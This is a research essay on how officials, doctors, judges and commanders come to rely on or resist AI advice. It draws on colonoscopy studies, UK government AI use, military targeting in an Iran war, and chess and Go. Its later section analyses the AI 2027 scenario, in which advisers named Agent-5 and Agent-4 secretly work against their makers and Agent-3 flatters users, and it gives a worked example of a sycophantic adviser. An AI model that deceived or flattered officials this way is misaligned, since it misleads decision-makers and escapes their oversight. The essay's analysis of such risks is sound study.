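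People often learn the opposite habit from hospital alerts. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and that a warning appears for 90 of these and for 10% of the safe ones. Doctors see 1,080 warnings, of which 990 are false. A doctor who overrides every warning is right 92% of the time, and checking each one carefully would take hours. But that doctor also overrides the 90 correct warnings. A high override rate in such a system is therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion, because most of the warnings are false.

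False alarms can also tire doctors who otherwise find a system useful. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, report that some doctors found the sound of their detection software's alerts especially disturbing, and that false markings could be exhausting.

The analyst stops looking for errors because checking usually turns up none, and the prescribing doctor stops reading warnings because there is usually no danger. A single system can cause both habits if it raises many false alarms but seldom misses a real problem.

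### Loss of skill

People who leave part of a task to a machine may become worse at doing it themselves. The best-known evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel. Doctors use it to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced adenoma-detection software in late 2021. From then on, the software was automatically on or off depending on the date.

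The researchers looked only at examinations done without the software. They compared 795 from roughly the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the software. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

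The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. Advanced adenomas and cancers are too rare for these figures to rule out harm.

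The comparison was not randomized. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that seasonal variation or a trend over time could also explain the result, and its search found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

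Even if the software did cause the decline, the doctors may have searched less actively because they had become used to markings on the screen, rather than lost a skill in the usual sense. They still did nearly half of their examinations without the software in the later period, and it seems unlikely that they forgot in three months what they had practised for decades. In a letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov say they think doctors may wait for the software's cues instead of searching systematically. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they had AI.

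In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change as "skill reallocation". If software reliably spots growths, a doctor can focus more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

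The trial by Pedersen and colleagues is the closest so far to a replication, and it found no loss of skill. Thirteen doctors in Norway did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had detection software, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
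|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were almost the same after the software was removed as before they had it. They did better while using it, but the improvement didn't last, and their unaided performance didn't measurably decline. However, some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

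The result for the experienced doctors is harder to reconcile with the Polish study. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%. The Norwegian data are compatible with no fall in the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp, or with a fall of up to 24%. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without the software, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, so a temporary effect could have worn off.

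Another possible reason is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the software much. The software did not raise their detection rate, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that algorithm aversion may have kept them from using it effectively. Doctors who largely ignore a tool have little chance to become dependent on it. The trial also used different software and did not count small polyps, so it doesn't refute the Polish result.

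AI may affect beginners differently because they are still learning the skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, followed six doctors in Poland and found that those who had trained with detection software had better results in later colonoscopies. With so few doctors, differences in talent could easily explain this result. Levartovsky and Kopylov, by contrast, fear that trainees who learn with AI may never develop an expert's way of searching.

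### From aversion to dependence

Together, these changes could turn a sceptic into someone who depends on an algorithm. An official who at first rejects its advice begins to follow it after seeing it do well. Because the advice is usually right, the official checks it less and gets less practice at judging such cases alone. The official's own judgment then becomes less accurate, which is a reason to rely on the algorithm even more.

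No study described here followed the same professionals through the whole sequence. The students who learned to use the share-price algorithm could not check its individual forecasts before the outcome was known. The colonoscopy studies measured doctors' detection without AI, but not whether those who had become worse at it then relied more on the software. There is therefore no direct evidence for the last step, from weaker skill to greater reliance.

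It is plausible, though, because greater reliance would be the correct response to a loss of skill. Suppose an official's typical error in estimating probabilities is 10 percentage points and the algorithm's is 5. If their errors are independent, the best weight on the algorithm's advice is 0.80. If the official's typical error grows to 20 points from lack of practice, the best weight rises to 0.94. The official would be right to rely more on the algorithm, but would also be less able to notice when it was wrong.

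The sequence can also stop early, when people never come to trust the algorithm and so keep practising their own judgment. Virginia's judges used their risk score less as time passed, and self-described financial experts accepted less advice from an AI that advised them on every decision. Neither group had much feedback that could have shown them the advice was good.

Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals schedule regular work without AI and measure doctors' performance separately with and without it. Separate measurements would at least reveal a decline. Regular work without AI may not prevent one, because the Polish doctors were already doing nearly half of their examinations without AI when their detection rate fell.

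## Reports of how ministers, civil servants and commanders use AI

Officials already use AI to draft text, summarize documents, answer questions and recommend actions, and they depend on it more for some of these tasks than for others. An official who asks for smoother wording has usually made the decision already, but one who approves a recommended target may be relying on the system to make the choice.

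The evidence comes from freedom of information (FoI) requests, parliamentary answers, interviews, leaks and software that detects AI-written text. It can't show how much weight officials give to AI advice, because nobody recorded what they thought before they received it.

### Drafting

In November 2026, a train passenger photographed an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, using ChatGPT on a speech. The Mail on Sunday said the aide had asked how to make the speech more "emotive", according to *PM’s speeches are mostly all his own work, says UK government*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Downing Street replied that the aide had sought feedback on an existing draft. The Press Association reported that ChatGPT's suggestions did not appear in the final speech.

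The Journal's *Burnham writes 'most' of his speeches, Downing Street says* quotes part of the chatbot's answer, which favoured one of two passages because it moved from miners to their families and the wider community. The next day, Burnham spoke of the working men's clubs, choirs and trade unions that had grown up around Welsh workplaces. A photograph can show that an aide consulted ChatGPT, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot influenced the speech, since the draft may already have contained those lines.

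Dunn (2026) interviewed dozens of current and former officials, advisers, technologists and MPs, most of them anonymously, for *The silent coup* in the New Statesman. Officials who help to introduce AI in government told him that text from a language model had entered an act of parliament and that they had chosen not to publicize it. Readers can't check anonymous interviews, and people who promote AI may overstate its progress, but the claim is at least consistent with official policy. The Ministry of Defence (2026) told parliament in April 2026 that its officials may use approved AI tools to help draft policy and legislation, though they remain responsible for the result.

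Text detectors can check far more documents than researchers could ask about in interviews. The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* used a commercial detector called Pangram to estimate that AI drafts one in ten words spoken in British parliamentary debates, up from almost none in 2024. The article also reports that a Dutch newspaper found AI had written many of Prime Minister Rob Jetten's social-media posts, including one commemorating a plane crash, and that he plans to keep using AI this way.

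AiF, a Russian newspaper, reports that the Telegraph ran Pangram, an AI-text detector, on 260 British government documents from a four-month period. In December 2026, the Telegraph reported that AI had helped to write 7% of them, or about 18, and had produced 85% of the text of one defence ministry report. AiF does not explain how the Telegraph chose the documents, so the 7% figure may not apply to government publications in general.

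False alarms are probably a smaller problem. Pangram claims one false positive in 24,000 texts. Even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, 260 human-written documents would produce about one false alarm. A correct alarm is harder to interpret. Mint's *Is AI writing taking over Westminster?* describes a political manifesto of nearly 70 pages that Pangram flagged as mostly AI-written. Its publisher said that one of the two authors had used a chatbot to compare their separate drafts and unify the style. If so, much of the wording came from AI even though people supplied the arguments.

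Detection software can't settle such a dispute because of how researchers train it. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* describes a method in which a chatbot summarizes each human text and then writes its own version from the summary. Because both versions make much the same points, a detector trained to tell them apart learns to recognize AI wording rather than where the ideas came from. An official who takes an idea from a chatbot and writes it up personally would probably escape detection.

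### Summarizing

A summary can affect a decision more than a draft does, because the reader often hasn't seen the original. Dunn reports that AI summarizes ministers' briefings, and that it helped to analyse departments' bids for money in the June 2025 Spending Review, which set their budgets. According to Army Technology's *UK MoD using AI to help prepare defence review outcome* (2024), a defence minister said AI was helping the team on Britain's defence review to analyse more than 8,000 responses totalling 2.2 million words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need almost 150 hours to get through them. A minister would have to trust the AI's account, although a team could check it against the responses.

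The most detailed evidence concerns asylum cases. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that the British Home Office uses two AI tools in every asylum decision. One summarizes the applicant's interview, and the other answers caseworkers' questions about policy on the applicant's country. Both use GPT-4o, a language model from 2024.

In the Home Office's pilot, 9% of the interview summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, and 23% of caseworkers were not fully confident in the tool's output. The department nevertheless gave the tool to all caseworkers in April 2026. From April to July, its experts checked 0.3% of the summaries. Open Rights Group reports that the error rate in these checks was higher than in the pilot.

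If 9% of 10,000 summaries are faulty, experts who check 30 at random (0.3%) will find about three of the 900 faulty ones, and caseworkers will have to notice the rest. Measuring an error rate of about 9% to within two percentage points takes roughly 800 checks, so checking 0.3% would be enough only if there were some 270,000 summaries. Caseworkers can catch errors by reading the full transcript, but then they lose much of the time the summary was supposed to save.

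Open Rights Group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, so its judgment that the department was careless is not neutral. Its figures are more reliable, because they come from ministers' answers and letters, FoI replies and the Home Office's own evaluation. A faulty summary may leave out an irrelevant detail or the reason the applicant fled, and the figures don't show how many decisions such faults changed.

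### Ministers who ask for advice

In 2025, New Scientist obtained part of the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reports that his department first refused the request because the history included personal prompts. The magazine then asked only for the prompts Kyle had written "in an official capacity", and the department released them.

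The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice* reports that Peter Kyle asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience, and what terms such as "quantum" meant. He asked for a recommendation only about podcasts. ChatGPT's answer about small businesses could have influenced policy, since it listed a lack of government support among the causes. But the records contain only prompts and replies, so they can't show whether Kyle acted on the replies. The government said ChatGPT did not replace the advice he received from officials.

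Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he often consulted chatbots for a second opinion. Such an interview shows how a leader wants to present the habit, but not which decisions it affected.

Unlike Kyle, his successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, appear not to use chatbots for ministerial work. The government said in reply to an FoI request of April 2026 that neither had done so since taking office in September 2025, Tech.eu reports. Both use AI privately, and Narayan has used ChatGPT for "core research" and background information. Ministers can't easily set aside at work what they learned from a chatbot at home, so counting only ministerial use may miss some of AI's influence.

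Their abstention is weak evidence of algorithm aversion. After the publicity about Kyle, any minister could expect to see official prompts in a newspaper, so even a minister who trusted the answers had a reason to avoid writing such prompts.

### Advice that arrives through staff

Ministers who don't use chatbots themselves can still depend on AI. When the government disclosed that Kendall and Narayan did not use chatbots for ministerial business, its spokesperson added that AI tools "support the work that they direct". Narayan also wants officials to use AI more. Koopman (2026), in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*, reports that Narayan ordered changes to guidance that had told staff to use AI only when necessary. Under the new version, staff are responsible for any content or decisions they make with AI.

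According to HeadTopics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy*, 27% of respondents to the 2025 Civil Service People Survey said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The share was 50% at the Treasury and 48% at the Foreign Office. Respondents estimated the time saved themselves, and an official may save an hour on meeting notes without using AI for policy questions.

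Official rules mostly govern what AI may write. The Irish Times reports the rules that Irish ministers described in answer to parliamentary questions.

| Irish department | What staff may do with AI | What staff may not do with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Use it as an aid | Generate government memos, ministerial speeches or parliamentary answers |
| Public Expenditure | Do background research | Generate material for the same kinds of document |
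| Transport | Produce first drafts of some documents | Draft parliamentary answers |
| Health | Use it for work with an approved business case | Create official documents directly |
| Enterprise | Do research, write first drafts and support decisions | Leave the value judgments to it |

The answers show what departments permit, but not whether staff comply. Even if all staff complied, AI could still influence the advice ministers receive. An official at Public Expenditure could ask a chatbot for the main arguments about a tax, then personally write every word of a memo presenting those arguments to the minister.

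Suppose staff give an AI's estimate a weight of $w_s$ when they prepare a briefing, and the minister gives the briefing a weight of $w_m$. If the minister's first view owes nothing to AI, then

$$\text{weight of the AI's estimate in the final view} = w_s \times w_m$$

If the weights are 0.8 and 0.7, their product is 0.56, so more than half of the minister's final estimate comes from a system the minister has never used.

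Advisers who use the same AI can also give a minister false reassurance. If three advisers make independent errors, typically of 20 percentage points, the average of their estimates has a typical error of 11.5 points. Suppose each adviser then averages their own estimate with one from the same AI, which also has a typical error of 20 points. Each adviser's typical error falls to 14.1 points, but the error of the three advisers' average stays at 11.5 because they all share the AI's mistakes. The advisers also disagree half as much, so the minister may feel more certain without being more accurate. If the AI's typical error were 5 points, the average's error would fall to about 6.3 points, and the advisers would be right to use it.

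### Commanders in the war against Iran

When the US military attacked Iran in February 2026, commanders used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help choose and strike targets. Manson's *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (2026) reports that the system draws on more than 150 data sources. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a Pentagon demonstration in which Maven assessed the forces available to respond to an observed threat and presented a commander with options.

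With Maven, 20 people in an Army corps did targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and more than 13,000 in 38 days.

DefenseScoop reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. A spokesperson for the command told Manson that the tools did not make targeting decisions. These statements establish who had formal authority, but not how carefully anyone reviewed each target. If 20 people review 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift, each target gets about 14 minutes of one person's time. This example illustrates how speed limits review, but it does not estimate the actual review time,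 since planners can prepare many targets before a war begins.

On the first day, two American missiles hit a school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarizes their account. The main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although walls had separated the school from the military area by about 2017. An analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a separate system.

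Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to officials cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The officials also blamed cuts in civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalize targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

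If the officials are right, the staff showed automation bias, because they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. But the old database entry could have misled them without any AI, so it is unclear whether Maven changed the outcome. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also cautions that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Even if he is right, that person could have relied heavily on the system's recommendation.

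Leaks about an inquiry can reveal failures that a government would rather hide, but the leakers may have their own reasons to blame software or political pressure. Early reports can also be wrong. Kahn and colleagues think initial reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, were probably wrong that operators had only seconds to review each target.

Commanders can also cause a disaster by rejecting a machine's output. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgment instead.

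The reports from Iran describe AI helping to choose targets, not to decide whether to fight. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the former US official Steven Feldstein argues that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet the fighting continued into November. Maven could help commanders work through a target list faster, but Trump and his advisers still had to judge whether destroying those targets would achieve their aims.

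## What the findings imply for officials with a superhuman AI adviser

Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027, a month-by-month story about the future of AI, in April 2025. In one of its two endings, powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders gain access to a system called Agent-5 in December 2027. Almost all of them talk to it for hours every day. Within a few months it is a "trusted advisor to most senior government officials". By mid-2028 it still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities "almost always" accept its recommendations. Agent-5 secretly serves its own aims, and the officials don't find out in time.

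This scenario is not evidence. It describes its account of what such capable systems would do as guesswork, like predicting the moves of a much better chess player. But the officials in it are human, so studies of how people treat advice can test how it portrays them.

AI 2027 claims that officials would use the adviser heavily and that within about six months they would approve nearly everything it recommended. These claims are separate, because an official could consult an AI all day and still reject much of its advice. Neither requires the AI to be irresistibly persuasive. AI 2027 holds that its plot would work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. In the other ending, the AI is loyal to a committee of company leaders and officials, who also receive what AI 2027 calls "extremely good advice".

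### Applying the known influences

A *superhuman adviser* gives better advice than the best human experts across the matters an official decides. It would deserve more reliance than any system in the experiments, because people usually give advice a weight of about 0.30, which loses most of the gain when the adviser is far more accurate than they are. The experiments can't show whether people would rely on it that much, since few involved such a large gap in accuracy. Officials would also have to notice the gap, which practitioners in Kotzian and colleagues' experiments often failed to do.

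Officials who did notice might find it hard to justify changing the advice. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) cites Vaccaro and colleagues' synthesis of experiments, in which people and AI working together did not, on average, outperform whichever of the two was better alone. The results varied between tasks, but they suggest that a minister who edits a superhuman adviser's recommendations could easily make them worse.

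A more accurate adviser makes fewer visible errors, so officials would have fewer occasions to lose trust in it, but they would still have some. If a well-calibrated AI makes 200 forecasts a year at 90% confidence, about 20 will be wrong. An official who expected near-perfection may take those errors as proof that the AI is overrated. The fall in trust after visible errors is one of the better-established findings, though most of the evidence comes from members of the public. Han and Ko found that trust can recover within a single session, so errors might delay officials' reliance on the AI more than prevent it.

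Officials would at first have good reason to override the advice when they have information the AI lacks. But they can share that information with the AI, and in the scenario, specially secured copies of Agent-5 handle classified material. The more officials share, the fewer private facts they have left to justify an override. This reasoning transfers well to a superhuman adviser because it depends on who has which information, regardless of how people feel about algorithms. It is less certain that officials would use their remaining private information well, since most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

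People who are confident in their own judgment tend to rely less on advice. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) cites research in which people's acceptance of algorithmic advice depended largely on their confidence in their own decisions. National security professionals gave advice little weight whatever its source, and politicians who have won several elections may be at least as sure of themselves. The comparison is only partly convincing, because ministers often decide on subjects outside their expertise.

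Officials would also find it easier to follow advice that matched their existing views, as Dutch police officers did. This habit reduces accuracy more when the adviser is better, but nothing in the police study suggests that a better adviser would weaken it. The finding probably applies fairly well to this setting, since the participants were working officials and ministers tend to hold strong views on policy.

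Officials may resist an AI's advice more on value-laden questions than on factual ones. In the study by Meincke and colleagues, people who had read an AI's moral advice favoured it more often than people who were only asked whose advice they would want. Part of the reluctance may fade once officials have read the advice. This is weak evidence about officials, since the participants judged advice about strangers' private problems.

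Fear of blame could push officials towards or away from an AI's advice, and the direction might change as AI improves. Today, a minister who lost a trade dispute after following a chatbot's advice would look foolish, but if everyone knew that the AI outperformed the best experts, a minister who had ignored its warning would look worse. The court studies suggest that this kind of pressure can change decisions, towards leniency in Kentucky and towards detention just before elections. But they can't show when public opinion about AI advisers would change, and an opposition party may blame the minister whatever happens.

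Time pressure probably makes officials rely more on an AI adviser, because someone with ten minutes can't check a long analysis. But there is little evidence for this. None of the experiments described so far isolated the effect of having less time, and the crew of the USS Vincennes, under extreme stress, disregarded a system that was correct.

When people are in a hurry, advice can also lose its qualifications before it reaches the person who decides. Hill calls this *qualification attrition*. Suppose an AI concludes that a blockade will probably work if two neighbouring states join it. An aide's summary keeps "will probably work" but omits the condition, and the minister approves the blockade without learning of it. The minister has relied on the AI more than its analysis justified, although nobody made an obvious mistake. Hill presents this as a theory and has no data on how often it happens.

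### Chess and Go players with superhuman programs

Chess and Go players have had superhuman advisers for years. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. Players measure strength in Elo points, which predict how often one player will beat another. No human Go player has exceeded 3,900 and the later AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, so people lose every match against it.

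Champions have reacted differently to losing to a computer. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that Garry Kasparov, who lost to the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, accused its makers of cheating and stood by the accusation for nearly 20 years. Ke Jie, then the world's top Go player, lost 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017 and concluded that no human had come near the truth about the game.

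Most competitive chess players study with chess programs but play without them. Correspondence chess is closer to the situation of an official with an AI adviser. The Spectator Australia explains that correspondence players may use computers freely and think about a move for days or weeks.

These players depend on engines, as chess programs are called. The Washington Times (2016) reports that Leonardo Ljubicic, the new correspondence champion, thought it impossible to get any significant result without engines and databases. He said his part was to feed the computer more good ideas than his opponent did. In that championship final, 87% of games were draws, as one would expect if both sides were following nearly flawless advice. According to a forum post, *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, 119 of the 136 games in the final that ended in 2022 were draws, and one player lost 13 of the other 17.

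Jon Edwards won that final on a tie-break, with 2 wins and 14 draws. By contrast, a player in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* recalls winning a major tournament in 1996 with nine more wins than losses, when the engines on sale were too weak to influence play much. In American Chess Magazine (2023), Edwards warns players against letting "human prejudices" lead them to inferior openings. He had given up a favourite defence because it now risked a loss.

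Correspondence chess players are the clearest example of experts who rarely override a superhuman adviser, but competition explains much of this. Players who reject good advice out of pride lose games and don't reach the final, while a minister who does the same may stay in office for years.

Tournament players show that people can also learn from a superhuman program and then decide better without it. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to score each move:

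$$\text{quality} = 100 - (\text{win rate after the program's move} - \text{win rate after the player's move})$$

A move that leaves the player 3 percentage points less likely to win than the program's choice would scores 97. The average quality of moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017.

The gains were largest for novel moves, which took a game into a sequence that nobody in the records had played. Before AlphaGo, novel moves were 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterward, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which almost closed the gap. Players did more than memorize the program's answers. About 40% of moves matched the program's choice, but the other 60% also improved. Moves after the twentieth improved too, and by then almost every game had reached a position the players couldn't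 have memorized.

The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that provides better evidence. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, unlike their peers with access.

Bilalić and colleagues looked for a similar jump in chess, using 11.6 million moves by leading players and their opponents from 1985 to 2021. The top 20 players improved gradually over the decades, but not noticeably faster after neural-network engines arrived in the late 2010s. The approximate ratings below, which are comparable within each game but not between the two, may explain why.

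| | Go | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Best human player | almost 4,000 | about 2,850 |
| Best program before neural networks | 2,000 | about 3,050 |
| Gain from neural networks | more than 3,000 | less than 30 |
| Top players' moves afterwards | Sharp improvement | No jump |

Go players went from programs much weaker than themselves to one far stronger. Chess players had been studying with superhuman engines since the mid-2000s, so a slightly better one taught them little. For officials too, how much AI improves on the advice they already have may matter more than when it becomes superhuman. If AI advisers improve gradually, there may be no moment when officials' behaviour visibly changes.

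The main difference between games and government is feedback. A Go game soon has a winner, and the players can replay it with a program to see how each move affected their chances of winning. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee, it made a move that it calculated a human would choose with a probability of 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, but *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes it as exceptionally strong. Players could test the idea in their own games. A minister who gives up a border province because an AI recommends it to prevent a war in 15 years can't replay events to see whether the war would have happened otherwise.

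A minister would also need to see the outcomes of many decisions to recognise a better adviser. If the minister is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, the minister would need about 30 independent decisions with clear outcomes to be reasonably sure that the AI is better. A foreign minister may need years to see how 30 major decisions turn out, whereas a Go player can check 30 moves in an afternoon.

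Even correct advice can be hard to use. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that an engine's evaluation often has little practical value for human players, because they would have to find a precise sequence of further moves to benefit from it. Similarly, a peace plan may work only if five ministries act in the right order. An official could sensibly choose a simpler plan that is less impressive on paper. The official could instead consult the AI at every step, but it would then be risky to stop consulting it halfway through a plan that nobody else understands.

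### Persuasion and flattery

Unlike a risk score, a conversational AI can answer an official's objections, and recent models are more persuasive than very skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) asked members of the British public to rate their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a person. Participants weren't told which they were talking to.

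The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and earned more if they were persuasive. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than that. Coaching based on the AI's arguments did not significantly improve the debaters' results.

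The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

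In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to a charity. The AI increased donations about three times as much as professional canvassers did.

Persuading the public is different from advising an official. In the study, the AI argued an assigned side, whereas an official asks an adviser for the best answer and usually has staff who will argue the other side. The participants also did not know their persuaders, and most had less reason than a minister to study the subject. The AI's advantage over people was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less).

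The effects also faded. Among participants surveyed again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. An adviser that an official consults every day could keep renewing its influence, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test repeated conversations on the same subject. Their results do suggest that an official could rely on an AI because it always has another argument, even though that is a poor reason to think it is right.

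Flattery could make officials rely more on an AI adviser while making its advice worse. In the AI 2027 story, an earlier system called Agent-3 gives conventional answers about politics unless it knows the user disagrees, and then it agrees with the user. The fictional president is used to flatterers and worries that AI systems might deceive him in the same way.

Suppose a minister is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and an honest AI on 90%, with independent errors. They agree 58% of the time, and when they agree, they are right 93% of the time. Now suppose the AI is trained to please, and repeats the minister's view in half the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. They now agree 79% of the time, but they are right in only 72% of those cases, and the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 75%. A minister who prefers agreeable advice would find this adviser more convincing, and anyone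 who counted accepted recommendations would also conclude that the two were working together better.

The Dutch police officers preferred recommendations that confirmed their judgment, which makes the danger of a flattering AI plausible, although none of the studies described so far tested one on officials. Their preference also suggests that flattery might work best on confident officials, who would resist an honest adviser most.

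### How quickly reliance might grow

Rivalry is probably the best reason to expect officials to rely on such an adviser quickly. In the scenario, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, the predecessor of Agent-5, despite signs that it is working against its makers. The committee fears losing its lead to a Chinese project that is only two months behind. Correspondence chess offers some support for this argument, since players can't compete at the top without engines. Governments are under less immediate pressure, because one bad decision rarely removes them and they can't easily see how much a rival's AI is helping. But the fear of falling behind may be enough to change their behaviour.

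An AI adviser could influence officials who never decide to trust it. Officials have more to read than they can manage, so they may let an AI summarize documents, and a minister who never opens a chatbot can still receive its estimates in briefings from staff. However, officials who use AI summaries may still want to choose the policy themselves, and analysts may discount the AI's forecasts before passing them on.

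Visible success would add to the pressure. In the story, the AI company's leaders become less sceptical of deferring to Agent-3 as it builds a good record on short-term decisions. Similarly, the students chose a share-price algorithm more often as they saw its results. Officials may extend their trust to a nuclear crisis, even though a good record on budgets and schedules is weak evidence that the same system can judge one. People also tend to check a system less when it has seldom been wrong.

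One reason to expect officials to be slow to rely on a superhuman adviser is that the experts in the experiment gave advice little weight. That habit might weaken with a superhuman adviser, because the advice in the experiment was far from superhuman and the experts had no time to see it succeed. The correspondence players, who were also experts, eventually gave up strong preferences of their own, but they saw clear results, which most officials would not.

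Slow feedback can also make officials trust an AI adviser more, because it hides the adviser's mistakes as well as its successes. Without proof that the advice is good or bad, how much they rely on it may depend on the adviser's reputation, its manner and what their colleagues do.

Legal duties and disagreement over aims would slow the formal delegation of decisions to AI. Officials are already formally responsible for decisions they make with AI, but that doesn't ensure that they review its advice carefully. In the AI 2027 scenario, even Agent-5 needs permission for high-level decisions. Disagreement over aims would slow delegation more than legal duties would, because a coalition partner or a parliament can refuse a plan even if everyone accepts the forecast behind it.

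Distrust could also slow reliance. A commander who has read the reports about Maven and the Minab school strike has reason to check an AI's advice more. No study described so far measured officials' trust before and after such a failure. The scenario includes a similar shock, when a newspaper publishes a leaked memo about Agent-4 and Congress issues subpoenas. The government tightens its control of the company but keeps using the AI, as people can do when they distrust a technology but are afraid to do without it.

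The officials' heavy use of the AI in the scenario is easier to believe than their near-total acceptance of its advice. Officials already use much weaker systems for reading and drafting, and a far better one would give them more reasons to do so. But judges, hiring managers and radiologists kept departing from algorithms that were on average more accurate than they were, in some cases for years. Those algorithms were only modestly better and couldn't respond to objections, so the comparison doesn't rule out the scenario. It does suggest that officials would need more than good advice to approve almost everything within six months, such as a severe crisis or strong pressure from a rival.

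### Facts, forecasts and goals

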